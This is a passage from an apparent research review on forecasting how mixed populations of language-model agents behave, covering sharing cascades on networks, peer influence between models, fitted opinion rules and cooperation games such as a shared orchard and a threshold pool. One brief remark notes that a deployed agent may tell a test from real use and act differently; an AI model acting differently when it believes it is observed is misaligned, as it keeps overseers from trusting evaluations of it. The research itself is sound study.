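| Police defunded | 9.9% | 30 | 30 | 55 |
| Right to own a gun | 4.4% | 15 | 15 | 70 |

The averaged response fails because it counts each number of contacts once, however many agents have it, which gives too much weight to rare agents. In these networks, 71 percent of agents had three to five contacts. Agents with ten or more made up 11 percent of the population but 94 percent of the average. Well-connected agents share a post after a smaller fraction of their contacts do so, and the forecast therefore overestimated how readily agents would share. It predicted that seeding 1 percent of agents or fewer would set off sharing across the whole network. Weighting each number of contacts by how common it is, or by how often a cascade reaches it, lowered the average error across all posts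 and networks from 14 points to 9 or 8.

The response measured with 155 contacts predicts too much spread when matched by the fraction of contacts who have shared the post, and too little when matched by their number. For an agent with three contacts, one sharer is a third of them, far above the fraction at which an agent with 155 contacts would share. Matching by fraction therefore predicts that the post will spread widely in every network, even from the smallest seed tested. Matching by number predicts that it will hardly spread, because an agent with three contacts can never see the dozen or so sharers needed.

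A standard correction cannot fix these errors. On a sparse network, with two contacts per agent on average, the averaged response underestimated sharing of the gun post. It gave an agent with one sharer among three contacts a 45 percent chance of sharing, when the measured chance was 82 percent, and so it missed a cascade that reached most of the network. Errors for two posts on the same network could differ by a factor of two even when both responses depended equally strongly on the number of contacts. The error depends on whether the response differs at the combinations of m and k that occur during the cascade.

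Averaging causes no error on a network where every agent has the same number of contacts. This may be why simpler measurements worked in groups where everyone faced the same situation. On an uneven network, the tester must know roughly how many contacts agents will have before deciding what to measure, but real networks change as accounts join and leave. The number of queries also grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has.

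Even a complete measurement of single agents can give a poor forecast if the theory oversimplifies the network. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* used stored GPT-4o responses to simulate the naming game on different networks. When the choice was between "she" and "he", populations in which any two agents could meet settled on "she" in at least 95 percent of runs. When each agent had only four fixed partners, populations settled on "he" in 71 to 100 percent of runs, depending on population size. In one case with Llama, sparse networks reached an agreement that fully mixed populations never reached, because partners who meet repeatedly develop related memories. A mean-field theory that treats an agent's contacts as independent would miss this effect, but a simulation using the same measured responses includes it.

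Position also affects how much a few unusual agents matter. On the most uneven network in that study, the median share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention was 3 percent when they held the best-connected positions, 16 percent when their positions were random and 35 percent when they held the least-connected ones. A maker whose agents hold the best-connected positions could therefore have influence over a population far out of proportion to its market share.

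### When the agents run on different models

Baumann and Starnini's agents all ran on mistral:7b, so they differed in position but not in maker. Baumann and Starnini suggest that a mixed population would need one measured response per model, but did not test this. One response per model should be enough if agents see only how many have shared, but may not be if they read each other's arguments, because the effect of a message can depend on which model wrote it.

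In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in seven open models from Google, Meta, Alibaba and OpenAI. An agent first classified a text, for example as sarcastic or literal. It then saw the answer and explanation of an agent that disagreed, and classified the text again. The researchers repeated each step ten times to estimate the probability of each answer before and after the agent saw the other's response. The influence score runs from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift toward the other agent's answer).

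An agent's consistency when alone poorly predicted how firmly it would hold its position. Google's Gemma 27B almost always gave the same sarcasm label in all ten repetitions, yet its average influence score was 0.89 when it heard from other agents. Across models and tasks, the more consistent models were if anything easier to sway. *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026) similarly reports that agents that performed visual tasks almost perfectly alone became highly susceptible to group pressure. Low within-agent variance in a solitary test therefore does not show that an agent will be predictable among other agents.

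Testing a model with copies of itself can overestimate or underestimate its susceptibility to other models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 17 to 79 percent less susceptible to other models than to a copy of itself, depending on the task, while Meta's Llama 70B was 13 to 27 percent more susceptible. A complete test would cover every combination of listener and speaker, which is 49 for seven models. But average scores varied about twice as much between listeners (a standard deviation of 0.19) as between speakers (0.10), so one response per model would probably capture much, but not all, of the effect.

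Differences in expertise, like differences in maker, can make a population harder to predict from measurements of single agents. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* describes 1,280 simulations in which agents exchanged beliefs about medical treatments. Adding models with specialist training more than doubled the shift in the group's consensus. A simple theory in which agents tend to keep their opinions reproduced the results for groups of generalists but was not enough to explain those for mixed groups.

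### Fitting a rule to a group that is already talking

El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, forecast the behaviour of a group of agents from different makers, though not from measurements of single agents. They let agents discuss a question, recorded every change of opinion, and fitted a rule from the Ising model to these changes. Physicists use this model to describe magnets whose atoms tend to line up with their neighbours.

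Each agent had a persona and voted on a question, which was either a mathematics problem with two answers to choose from or a political statement to agree or disagree with. In each of eight rounds, agents read the latest messages from their neighbours on a fixed network, voted again and wrote a new message. Every link was friendly or unfriendly. The prompt put messages from friendly neighbours under a heading for sources the agent tends to agree with, and messages from unfriendly ones under a heading for sources it tends to disagree with.

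Write each opinion as +1 or −1. Let F be the sum of an agent's friendly neighbours' opinions and U the sum of its unfriendly neighbours' opinions. The probability that the agent holds opinion +1 in the next round is

P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ʰ), with h = g + (β₀ + β⁺)F + (β₀ − β⁻)U

Here g is the agent's own leaning, which depends on its persona and the question. Of the three couplings, β₀ is the pull of any neighbour, β⁺ is the extra pull of a friendly one, and β⁻ is the push away from an unfriendly one. In an invented example, an agent has no leaning of its own and places a total weight of 1 on each friendly neighbour and 0.2 on each unfriendly one. If two friendly neighbours choose +1, and one friendly and one unfriendly neighbour choose −1, then h = 2 − 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the agent chooses +1 with probability 0.69.

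In the main experiments, which used groups of 32 agents on one of four models, the fitted weight on friendly neighbours was between 0.99 and 3.03. The weight on unfriendly neighbours never exceeded 0.73 but was usually positive, which means that agents mostly moved toward their neighbours' opinions even when the prompt described those neighbours as people they tend to disagree with. A simpler rule with a single coupling, in which unfriendly neighbours repel an agent as strongly as friendly ones attract it, sometimes predicted little better than chance.

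El and colleagues created the mixed group of 64 agents by running each of 32 personas twice, once on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and once on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They fitted the rule on half the questions and tested it on the other half, using the same network throughout.

Agents keep their opinions most of the time, so a forecast of no change would look accurate. El and colleagues therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages the success rate over four cases: agents that switch to +1, switch to −1, stay at +1 and stay at −1. Predicting the next round by copying each agent's current opinion scores 100 percent on the two cases where agents stay and 0 percent on the two where they switch, for an average of 50 percent. The table gives results for forecasts of the next round and of whole runs. The only opinions used in a whole-run forecast are those the agents held before the discussion.

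| Basis of the forecast | Politics, next round | Mathematics, next round | Politics, whole run | Mathematics, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the known opinion | 50.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 57.7 |
| Persona and question only | 51.7 | 48.4 | 51.7 | 48.4 |
| Persona, question and the group's average opinion | 57.3 | 75.0 | 56.3 | 70.9 |
| Rule with three couplings | 81.9 | 80.0 | 70.4 | 67.4 |

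The score of about 80 percent is well above the 50 percent from copying. But on mathematics, a mean-field forecast that ignores the links and uses only the group's average opinion comes within five points of that score, and does better over whole runs. Knowing who talks to whom improved the forecasts much more on the political statements than on mathematics.

The rule contains no term for an agent's model, but it worked for both the GPT and DeepSeek agents. It scored 83.9 percent for the GPT agents and 79.8 percent for the DeepSeek agents on politics, and 74.5 and 83.5 percent respectively on mathematics. This is compatible with Laustsen and colleagues' finding that influence depends on the pairing, because predicting which of two answers an agent will give is easier than predicting how far its probabilities will move, and El and colleagues did not compare their rule with one that has separate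 couplings for each pairing. They also tested only one mixed group on one network, with a single run per question.

A more basic limitation is that the couplings come from agents that were already interacting, so someone must run the population, or a very similar one, before the rule can forecast the population's answers to new questions. This makes the method closer to early warning from the first week of a simulated town than to a test of agents before they meet.

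Before any discussion, 30 percent of the single-model groups running GPT-4o-mini had a right-leaning majority on political statements, compared with 75 percent of those running Google's Gemma. After eight rounds, the shares had risen to 37 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 96 percent for Gemma. Both moved to the right although they started on different sides, so observing agents individually would not have been enough to predict the direction of the drift.

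The same experiments also show that better measurement cannot make the outcome of a single run fully predictable. El and colleagues ran each single-model group four times with identical personas, questions and links, and the runs often ended differently. For instance, the first majority stayed intact in one run and was overturned in another. The fitted rule could still predict how common each kind of outcome would be, with an average error of about 3 percentage points on mathematics and 5 on politics. A host could use such a forecast to estimate how often groups will go wrong, but not to identify which groups will.

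### Strategies that models write in advance

Willis and colleagues removed one source of uncertainty by collecting strategies from Claude, Gemini and GPT models and fixing each strategy before play. For each of three games, every model wrote 512 strategies under instructions to favour the group and 512 under instructions to favour itself, then translated each one into code. The code can respond to other players' moves but does not change, so a tester can examine it thoroughly and run it in groups of hundreds without querying the model again.

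Willis and colleagues took a behavioural fingerprint of each strategy, which lists how often the strategy cooperates after every possible history of a seven-round game with three opponents. Anywhere from zero to three opponents may cooperate in each round, so there is 1 possible history before the first round, 4 before the second and 4,096 before the seventh, for a total of 5,461 across all seven rounds. Since some strategies involve chance, the researchers tested each history 30 times.

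A fingerprint contains a lot of information, but its average can be misleading. In the public goods game, the selfish strategies of all three models cooperated only 8 to 14 percent of the time on average. Yet groups made up entirely of Gemini's selfish strategies achieved good results, while groups of GPT's came close to the worst possible. Gemini's selfish strategies cooperated far more than the others in every round except the last. The average mostly reflects what a strategy does in that round, because three quarters of all histories lead up to it.

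Fingerprints from four-player games also did not predict what happened in larger groups. In a second game, players harvested a shared resource that regrew only if they left enough of it. Gemini's strategies did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture of instructions. In groups of 64, they achieved only half of the possible welfare, on a scale from the worst outcome to the best, even when every strategy came from instructions to favour the group. Claude's and GPT's strategies from the same instructions did well at every size up to 256. Responses measured in Baumann and Starnini's agents at one group size likewise did not hold at another.

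Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instructions chosen by users who earned more. Strategies from all three models met in the same games. When users played in groups of four, the population ended up at 65 percent of the possible welfare in the public goods game and 91 percent in the resource game. In groups of 64, the figures were 4 and 15 percent, and selfish instructions took over in all three games. GPT's selfish strategies alone made up 65 percent of the population in the large public goods games. The makers' shares thus depended on how well their agents did against one another, which can't be determined from the fingerprint of a single strategy. Willis and colleagues present these results as signs of risk and not as precise predictions, since price, habit and brand also influence real users' choices.

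### Forecasting a model from a few test scenarios

Exhaustive measurement is feasible only in very simple situations. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models in game scenarios. They developed a method that forecasts a model's behaviour in new scenarios from its behaviour in only 5 to 10 others. On average, the forecasts explained about half the variance in behaviour (R² = 0.51), and the highest R² was 0.70.

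This is a useful result from so few tests, but it concerns the decisions of single models. Forecasting a population would require putting these estimates into a theory or simulation, where errors can grow. Baumann and Starnini calculated that a network amplifies small errors in the measured response most strongly near a tipping point, where a host would most want a reliable forecast.

Za and colleagues also found that model families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". A host that gives this instruction to every agent in a mixed population could therefore make the agents less alike. A tester who tried it on only one family might predict the wrong direction of effect for others.

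Models seemed to favour copies of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were said to be correlated with their own. Their cooperation depended on expecting the other agent to choose the same way. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* reports that models differ drastically in how they respond to information about how similar another agent is. The effect of adding another maker's agent to a mixed population may therefore depend on whether the others know about it.

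### When a deployed agent differs from the one tested

All forecasts of this kind assume that an agent responds in the population as it did in the measurement. Baumann and Starnini state this assumption, and it holds almost by design for their agents, because the model, settings and prompt were the same in both. A deployed agent, however, receives text that no tester wrote. It may also be able to tell a test from real use and act differently. Their experiment could not have revealed this, because the measurement and the population looked the same to the agents.

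Even if the tester measures each decision correctly, the prediction can be wrong when agents remember their earlier decisions, because the formula for F(m, k) treats successive decisions as independent. Suppose an agent shares with probability 0.3 when tested without memory. Over three exposures, the formula gives a 66 percent chance that it shares at least once. If the agent remembers declining and repeats that answer, the chance is only 30 percent. Testing without memory cannot distinguish the two cases because the probability of sharing at the first exposure is the same in both.

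The naming-game researchers could measure the response to every possible memory because, with two words, there were only 1,365 memories. With ten words, each meeting has 100 possible outcomes, so five meetings give about ten billion memories. An assistant with weeks of correspondence has far too many possible memories to measure the response to each one.

Baumann and Starnini propose adding variables step by step, such as persona and then history, until the forecast matches the full simulation. This would show how much detail a forecast needs, but it requires running the full simulation, which measuring single agents was meant to avoid. The approach makes most sense if a tester can calibrate it on a small population and then apply it to many larger ones.

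Personas make the response differ from agent to agent, and their effect may depend on the situation. In *More at Stake* (2026), five models played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of different sizes. When no payoff was larger than 1, all five cooperated more under a selfish persona than under a cooperative one. With larger payoffs, Claude and Gemini cooperated more under the cooperative persona. A tester who measured a persona's effect at one scale of payoffs could therefore predict the wrong direction at another. The language of the game also changed how much models cooperated.

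Finally, measurements can go out of date when makers replace their models. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in one-round social dilemmas, and they cite earlier findings that models with stronger reasoning cooperate less. A tester who measured an older, more cooperative model would overestimate how much its successor cooperates. Testers can keep a copy of an open model such as mistral:7b, but a company can change the model behind a commercial agent without changing the agent's name or instructions. In a mixed population, each maker does this on its own schedule. After every change, a tester would need to measure the new model's responses and, where agents read each other's messages, its effect on every other model in the population.

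## Game experiments with same-model and mixed-model groups

The most direct way to measure the effect of mixing models is to run the same game with same-model groups and with a mixed group. Suppose each of five models plays in a group of five copies of itself, and then one copy of each plays in a mixed group. If the models do not affect one another, the mixed group's result should equal the average of the five same-model results, and a host could forecast it from tests that each maker runs on its own agents. The experiments below are all forms of cross-play, which developers can also use as a training target.

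### A river to clean and an orchard to preserve

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play two grid games about shared resources. In OpenCleanup, agents score by eating apples, which grow only while a river is clean enough. Any agent can clean the river, which benefits everyone but takes time the agent could spend eating. In OpenHarvest, six patches of trees start full of apples. An eaten apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and regrowth slows steeply as their number falls. Once agents eat a patch bare, it produces nothing for the rest of the trial.

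Each agent is told in its prompt that only its own score counts. Agents cannot talk and see only the area around them. They must discover some of the rules, such as which combination of tools removes each kind of waste and how ripe each colour of apple must be to score the most. The map and rules stay the same for five trials of up to 400 steps. Each agent carries a short list of its own notes from one trial to the next, so it can learn about the game and the other agents.

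Guo and colleagues tested eight models in groups of five copies of the same model. They then put five of these models in a mixed group, which they call the arena, with one agent each on Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash. Every group played on the same three seeds, the numbers that determine the random draw of map and rules. The researchers rotated the models' seats between seeds so that no model always had the same starting position, but with five seats and three seeds, no model played from every seat.

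The table shows how the five arena models did in the orchard among their own copies.

| Model | Points per agent | Apples eaten at the best-paying stage | Points per apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 13.5 | 72% | 0.84 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 10.2 | 52% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 9.3 | 46% | 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.9 | 37% | 0.62 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 8.6 | 37% | 0.63 |

Claude's agents led because they waited until apples were worth most and left some hanging so that others could regrow. Dividing the first column by the last gives about 16 apples per Claude agent and about 14 for each of the others, so timing contributed more than restraint.

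No group kept its orchard alive for the full 400 steps. GPT-6 Sol and the three open models ate the last apple early in every trial and did not improve with experience. The orchard lasted much longer with five Claude agents, and longest in the second trial. In later trials it died sooner, because nearly all the agents had concluded that the others, which were also copies of Claude, would take whatever they left.

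Claude lost its advantage in the arena, where its return fell to the level of the other models and the orchard died as early as it did in those models' own groups. In one run, Claude's agent noted that its rivals had stripped every patch by about step 50 to 65. In another it wrote, "Leaving apples there to regrow is futile. Eat fast." Claude still picked apples at their most valuable stage but stopped leaving any to regrow. The five same-model returns average 10.1 points, and the mixed group probably scored below that, since Claude fell to the others' level and some of them gained only slightly.

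In the river game, by contrast, Claude's agent kept cleaning, and its share of the work grew from trial to trial, while the DeepSeek and Qwen agents almost stopped. It continued even after detecting that one of the others never cleaned. The mixed group ate more apples than any same-model group except Claude's. However, the models that cleaned least gained the most, and Claude's agent earned far less than it had in a group of its own copies.

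### Why one agent could save the river but not the orchard

Guo and colleagues measured the incentives in both games with groups of GPT-6 Luna. They told some agents to care about the whole group and the rest only about their own score, and varied the number of cooperators from zero to five. In the orchard game, selfish agents earned more no matter how many of the others cooperated. In the river game, a single cooperator among selfish agents earned more than agents in an entirely selfish group, because no apples grow unless someone cleans the river.

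The two kinds of cooperation also differ in how much they depend on other agents. Cleaning a stretch of river helps even if nobody else cleans, but leaving an apple on a tree helps only if all the neighbouring agents leave it too. Agents in the orchard could fire a beam that sent another agent back to a starting point and froze it for 12 steps. Claude's agent used the beam on the agent that was stripping the most apples, and noted that one or two hits had not stopped the stripping.

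Testing Claude with copies of itself would therefore have predicted its behaviour in the river game, but not its earnings. In the orchard game, it would have predicted neither. Copies of one model do not always behave alike. In one group of five GPT-6 Luna agents, one ate 39 apples in a trial without cleaning anything, while another cleared 49 cells of waste and ate none. For nearly every model, fewer agents took part in the cleaning as the trials went on. With Claude this looked like a division of labour, since total cleaning stayed high. With both GPT-6 models, total cleaning and returns fell, which suggests free-riding.

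### A target that one agent can miss

Huynh and colleagues made a more exact comparison using a game in which six players must together pay 120 units into a common pool. They ran 1,500 games with mixed groups, covering every pair of five models and every way of dividing the six seats between two models. When all six players were copies of the same model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and xAI's Grok 4.20 always reached the target, while Qwen3-235B reached it in 2 percent of games.

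Averaging these success rates across the six seats predicts that groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent would succeed in 84 percent of games. They succeeded in 11 of 30, or 37 percent, as the first section described. For groups of five Qwen agents and one Grok agent, the average predicts 18 percent, but they succeeded in most games.

Adding up contributions predicts the results of mixed groups better than averaging success rates. In single-model groups, a Gemini agent contributes 20.0 units on average, a Qwen agent 18.4 and a Grok agent 35.1. At those rates, five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent would contribute 118.4 units, and five Qwen agents and one Grok agent would contribute 127.1. Both totals fall on the correct side of the 120-unit target, although they don't account for the first group's occasional successes. Of the 323 failed mixed games that included Qwen, 92 percent would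 have succeeded if Qwen's agents had contributed 2 units instead of nothing in the last round and all other moves had stayed the same.

Such sums can work only if agents behave in mixed groups roughly as they do among copies of themselves. In this game, several models did so because they hardly responded to incentives. The risk that players would lose their savings if the target was missed varied from 0 to 100 percent. Below 50 percent, a group does best if nobody pays, yet four of the five models paid about the same at every risk above zero. Four models also paid at zero risk, when paying could only lose them money. When asked in separate calls, three of the models mostly identified the better strategy at each level of risk, but they did not follow it in the game.

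Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted partners that always paid nothing, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group. They calculated the best response to each by checking every possible sequence of moves. Agents played the best response in only 186 of 1,000 games. In all 186, it was to pay an equal share, which most models did anyway. When partners always paid 4, the group would reach the target without the agent's money. GPT-5.6 Luna paid only 4.5 units over the whole game in that case, but Grok paid about 33, half of it after the pool had reached the target.

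The agents reacted to their partners, as the first section showed, but often not in the way that would have earned them the most. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed 10.5 units instead of its usual 20 when grouped with five Grok agents, while Qwen did not cut its contributions when Grok agents joined. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) gives another example of weak adaptation. Humans cooperated 56.1 percent of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed, but most of the open models tested showed no such drop.

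An agent that ignores incentives negotiates poorly, but its behaviour is easy to predict as long as its instructions stay the same. When Huynh and colleagues deleted two phrases that hinted at an equal split, Qwen's average contribution rose from 18.4 to 34.7 units, and its same-model groups reached the target. All the mixed-model games used the original wording, so one Qwen agent might not have spoiled a Gemini group's results under the revised prompt.

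The payoffs from the mixed games also suggest that the mix of models could change over time if users copied whichever agent earned more, in a direction that depends on population size. In a population of six, which is a single group, the simulation favoured Qwen, because the player that contributes least within any one game keeps the most. When missing the target carried a 90 percent risk, the resulting groups reached the target 47 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for groups of randomly chosen models. In a population of 30, the simulation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, and the switch from Qwen to Gemini came at only seven or eight agents.

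### Teams that have to act together

Agents can succeed in the games above without planning together. Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, tested teams of three in a survival world called ALEM, where agents explore, craft tools, trade and fight. Each team has a warrior, a forager and a miner. On the hardest setting, an agent that attempts another's speciality succeeds a tenth of the time. Some tasks require two or three agents to act on the same target in the same step, and others require one agent to start something and another to finish it within a few steps. Agents can send each other messages.

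Coordination reward comes from these joint tasks, and base reward from everything else. Each is a percentage of the most a team could earn. Tessera and colleagues ran six mixed teams on the hardest setting and compared each with the average score of its three models in same-model teams. The table shows the coordination results, and its last column gives the change in base reward. Most of the scores are calculated here from the published same-model results and differences.

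| Mixed team | Coordination, average of same-model teams | Coordination, mixed team | Coordination, weakest same-model team | Change in base reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sizes of Gemma 4 | 7.2 | 5.9 | 3.2 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B | 10.2 | 7.3 | 4.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Qwen3.6 27B | 9.6 | 7.4 | 4.2 | +0.5 |
| GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6 27B | 6.7 | 3.7 | 4.2 | +1.8 |
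| Gemini 3.1 Pro as warrior, two Gemma 4 models | 11.9 | 5.0 | 8.8 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as miner, the same Gemma models | 11.9 | 8.6 | 8.8 | +1.0 |

Every mixed team coordinated worse than the average for same-model teams of its members. The mean shortfall was 3.3 percentage points, about a third of that average. In the last three rows, the mixed team also scored below the weakest of the three same-model teams, though two of these gaps are too small to mean much.

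Base reward rose in five of the six teams, by 1.1 points on average across all six. The scoring may partly explain this. A team is rewarded only once for each achievement, whichever agent unlocks it, so three agents with different habits may unlock more achievements than three copies of one model that all attempt the same things. Different habits give no such advantage on a joint task, because the agents must choose the same target at the same time.

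Messages appear to matter a lot for joint tasks. When the researchers removed them, coordination fell from 17.5 to 5.3 percent for teams of Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 8.8 to 3.8 percent for teams of Gemma 4 31B. Gemini's agents also discussed timing more often than Gemma's, in 36 percent of their messages compared with 22 percent. Tessera and colleagues suggest that agents from different models may have to reconcile their ways of communicating and planning, but they did not test this explanation.

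The last two rows of the table describe the same three models in different roles. Reassigning the roles changed the coordination score by 3.6 points, which is more than the average loss from mixing models. Role assignment matters only in mixed teams, so part of the measured loss may come from putting models in roles that do not suit them. Separating the two effects would require testing all six role assignments for each trio.

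A model's general ability is a poor guide to whether it will make a good partner. GPT-5.4 had the second-highest base reward of the 13 models on the hardest setting, at 11.8 percent, but a coordination score of only 4.2 percent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) similarly reports no correlation between general capability and performance on a shared task across eight models, each tested in groups of ten copies of itself.

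When one strong agent can do most of the thinking, a mixed pair can score above the average of the two models' same-model pairs. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), two agents each saw part of a puzzle and had to combine what they knew. Same-model pairs of GPT-4.1 nano, a weak model, scored 0.35 out of 1, while same-model pairs of the three stronger models scored between 0.80 and 0.93. Pairs of nano and a stronger model scored 0.71 to 0.76, above the averages of 0.58 to 0.64. This held whether the stronger model came from nano's maker, OpenAI, or another company, but only one mixed pair had a single maker, which is too few to rule out a difference.

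The order in which agents speak can also affect how well they do. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) describes pairs of agents that had to agree on a route through a maze. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did. In one exchange that GPT-4.1 mini opened, o3 partly copied its partner's less careful way of describing the maze.

The clearest case of a simple average comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) combined one Grok 3 Mini agent, whose same-model teams averaged 14.9 points, with one to four o4-mini agents, whose same-model teams averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored between those two averages. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of models.

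### Mixed groups in conversation

Mixing models can also change how agents behave when they have no score to maximise. *Who Am I, and Who Else Is Here?* (El Kandoussi, 2026) ran 208 group chats under twelve conditions. In most of them, agents running on seven models planned a food delivery app with a budget of €50,000. The prompt gave each agent a neutral name such as "Agent-A" and a list of the others, but no role. Two AI judges then labelled each message for behaviours such as small talk, leadership, agreement and technical detail.

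An agent's profile is the share of its messages that show each of five behaviours. Cosine similarity compares the proportions in two profiles and ranges from 0, when they have no behaviours in common, to 1, when the proportions are identical. The average similarity between agents was 0.56 in mixed groups and 0.85 in groups of eight copies of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure comes from 21 runs.

This does not show that the models changed one another. If each model simply had its own style and kept it in every group, a mixed group would still be more varied than a group of copies. Detecting an effect of mixing requires comparing each model's profile in mixed groups with its profile among copies of itself, but El Kandoussi ran a same-model group for only one of the seven models. Unlike the same-model groups, the mixed chats also contained an eighth agent that produced only error messages, which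 El Kandoussi included to see how the others would respond.

Other conditions give better evidence that the models' styles are not fixed. When the prompt used the agents' real model names, similarity rose from 0.56 to 0.77, as the agents gave more technical detail and led and agreed less. With an empty prompt, similarity rose to 0.89, making seven different models about as alike as eight copies of one model. A host's choice of what to call the agents can remove much of the variety gained by using several makers.

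Testing the agents alone would have revealed little about their behaviour in these chats. Only 4 percent of messages from isolated agents showed any of the labelled behaviours, compared with 64 percent in the mixed groups. Part of this gap is inevitable, since an agent alone has nobody to agree with or lead. But technical detail, which requires no audience, was also less common among isolated agents, at 4 percent compared with 39 percent in the mixed groups.

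### Narrow within a model, wide between models

Groups of agents running the same model tend to lack the uncooperative minority found in human groups. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) had 540 agents draw supplies from a shared store in groups of four. Each agent then stated how much it would take for each average amount the others might take. Based on these answers, 92 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents, 95 percent of Amazon Nova Pro agents and all Llama 4 Maverick agents belonged to one cooperative type, whose members adjust what they take to what others take. None were free riders, who take as much as they can whatever the others do, compared with about 30 percent of participants in comparable human experiments.

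Downes and colleagues point out a flaw in the game. Every request to the store succeeded in full, so no agent could harm another or gain by free-riding. The absence of free riders may therefore reflect the game and not the models. Still, in one version, where agents had to take at least 13.75 units per round on average to survive, between 22 and 32 percent of each model's agents went bankrupt. This is odd, because taking more would have harmed no one. These agents seem to have followed the story of a scarce resource instead of the actual rules.

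The three models came from different makers, but nearly all their agents were of the same type, so mixing them would have added little variety in disposition.

*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares LLM agents with humans in a game with a real conflict of interest. Each player in a network repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with all its neighbours or betray them all. On a grid of 625 players, where everyone had four neighbours, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 0.069 for agents on Llama 4 and 0.170 for humans. Giving agents different temperatures did not widen the spread. On an uneven network, where players had between 2 and 16 neighbours, the agents' standard deviation rose to 0.148, close to the human 0.158. This suggests that much of the difference between copies on that network probably came from their positions in it.

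Average behaviour varied much more between models. The nine models that the researchers tried on the grid cooperated to markedly different degrees under the same rules. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested a larger set of 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Models differed much less in games that reward matching the other player's choice and in contests such as auctions. Affonso concludes that agents from different makers should be interchangeable in competitive settings but not in cooperative ones.

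A model's maker predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did, but some makers' models changed greatly over time. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 percent with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano, while that of Google's rose from 8.3 percent with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8 percent with Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the differences between models may come from their opponents. Affonso tested the largest models only against scripted players, and only once per condition, whereas the smaller ones also played each other. This could partly explain why Anthropic's large models cooperated about 70 percent of the time and its small ones about 40 percent.

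How models respond to a partner's last move says more about mixed pairs than their average cooperation does. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 percent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 percent after a betrayal. GPT-5 Nano cooperated 2.1 and 1.0 percent of the time in the same situations. If a partner cooperates with probability y, Claude should cooperate in the next round with probability

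0.045 + (0.928 − 0.045) × y

With GPT-5 Nano as the partner, y is about 0.015, so Claude should cooperate about 6 percent of the time after the first round. Because Claude almost always cooperates in the first round, its average over ten rounds should be about 15 percent. The pair's average should be about 8 percent, well below the 36.5 percent average of the two models' overall cooperation rates. Nobody has tested this pair, but the calculation shows how a model that reciprocates can behave much like its partner.

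Two models with similar average cooperation rates can also differ in the last of ten rounds, when a partner can no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 percent of the time in that round, while Gemini 3 Pro, which had cooperated more than half the time until then, never did. Tewolde and colleagues, who found no cooperation in one-round dilemmas, added mechanisms designed to make cooperation advantageous. How well these mechanisms worked in mixed populations varied greatly, so a host's rules may matter as much as its choice of models.

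### How far to trust the average

A mixed group's result matches the average of its models' same-model results when each agent adds its own share and behaves the same whoever else is present. Few of these games meet both conditions, but the way individual actions combine often indicates whether the average will be too high or too low. If one capable agent is enough, as in the divided puzzles, the mixed group tends to do better than the average. If any agent can spoil the result or several must act together, as in the orchard and the joint tasks in ALEM, it tends to do worse. In games with a fixed target, it can do either, depending on whether the sum of the agents' actions falls above or below the target.

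The amount of evidence varies greatly by game. Huynh and colleagues played 30 games with each division of seats between two models, enough to distinguish 37 percent from 84 percent. The ALEM results come from ten seeds per mixed team, or 20 for the team of Gemma models. If each team were equally likely to land above or below its average, all six would land below it one time in 64. But the six are not independent, because two consist of the same models and all share same-model results with others. Tessera and colleagues call the findings initial evidence.

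The arena has the weakest statistical support, with only three seeds for one combination of models. The five trials per seed are not independent, because the agents kept their notes between trials and the map stayed the same. Claude's loss in the orchard is still believable because its notes contain an explanation for the change and the measured incentives support it. But the other four models were not replaced one at a time, so it is unclear whether the orchard would have survived longer with one or two different partners.

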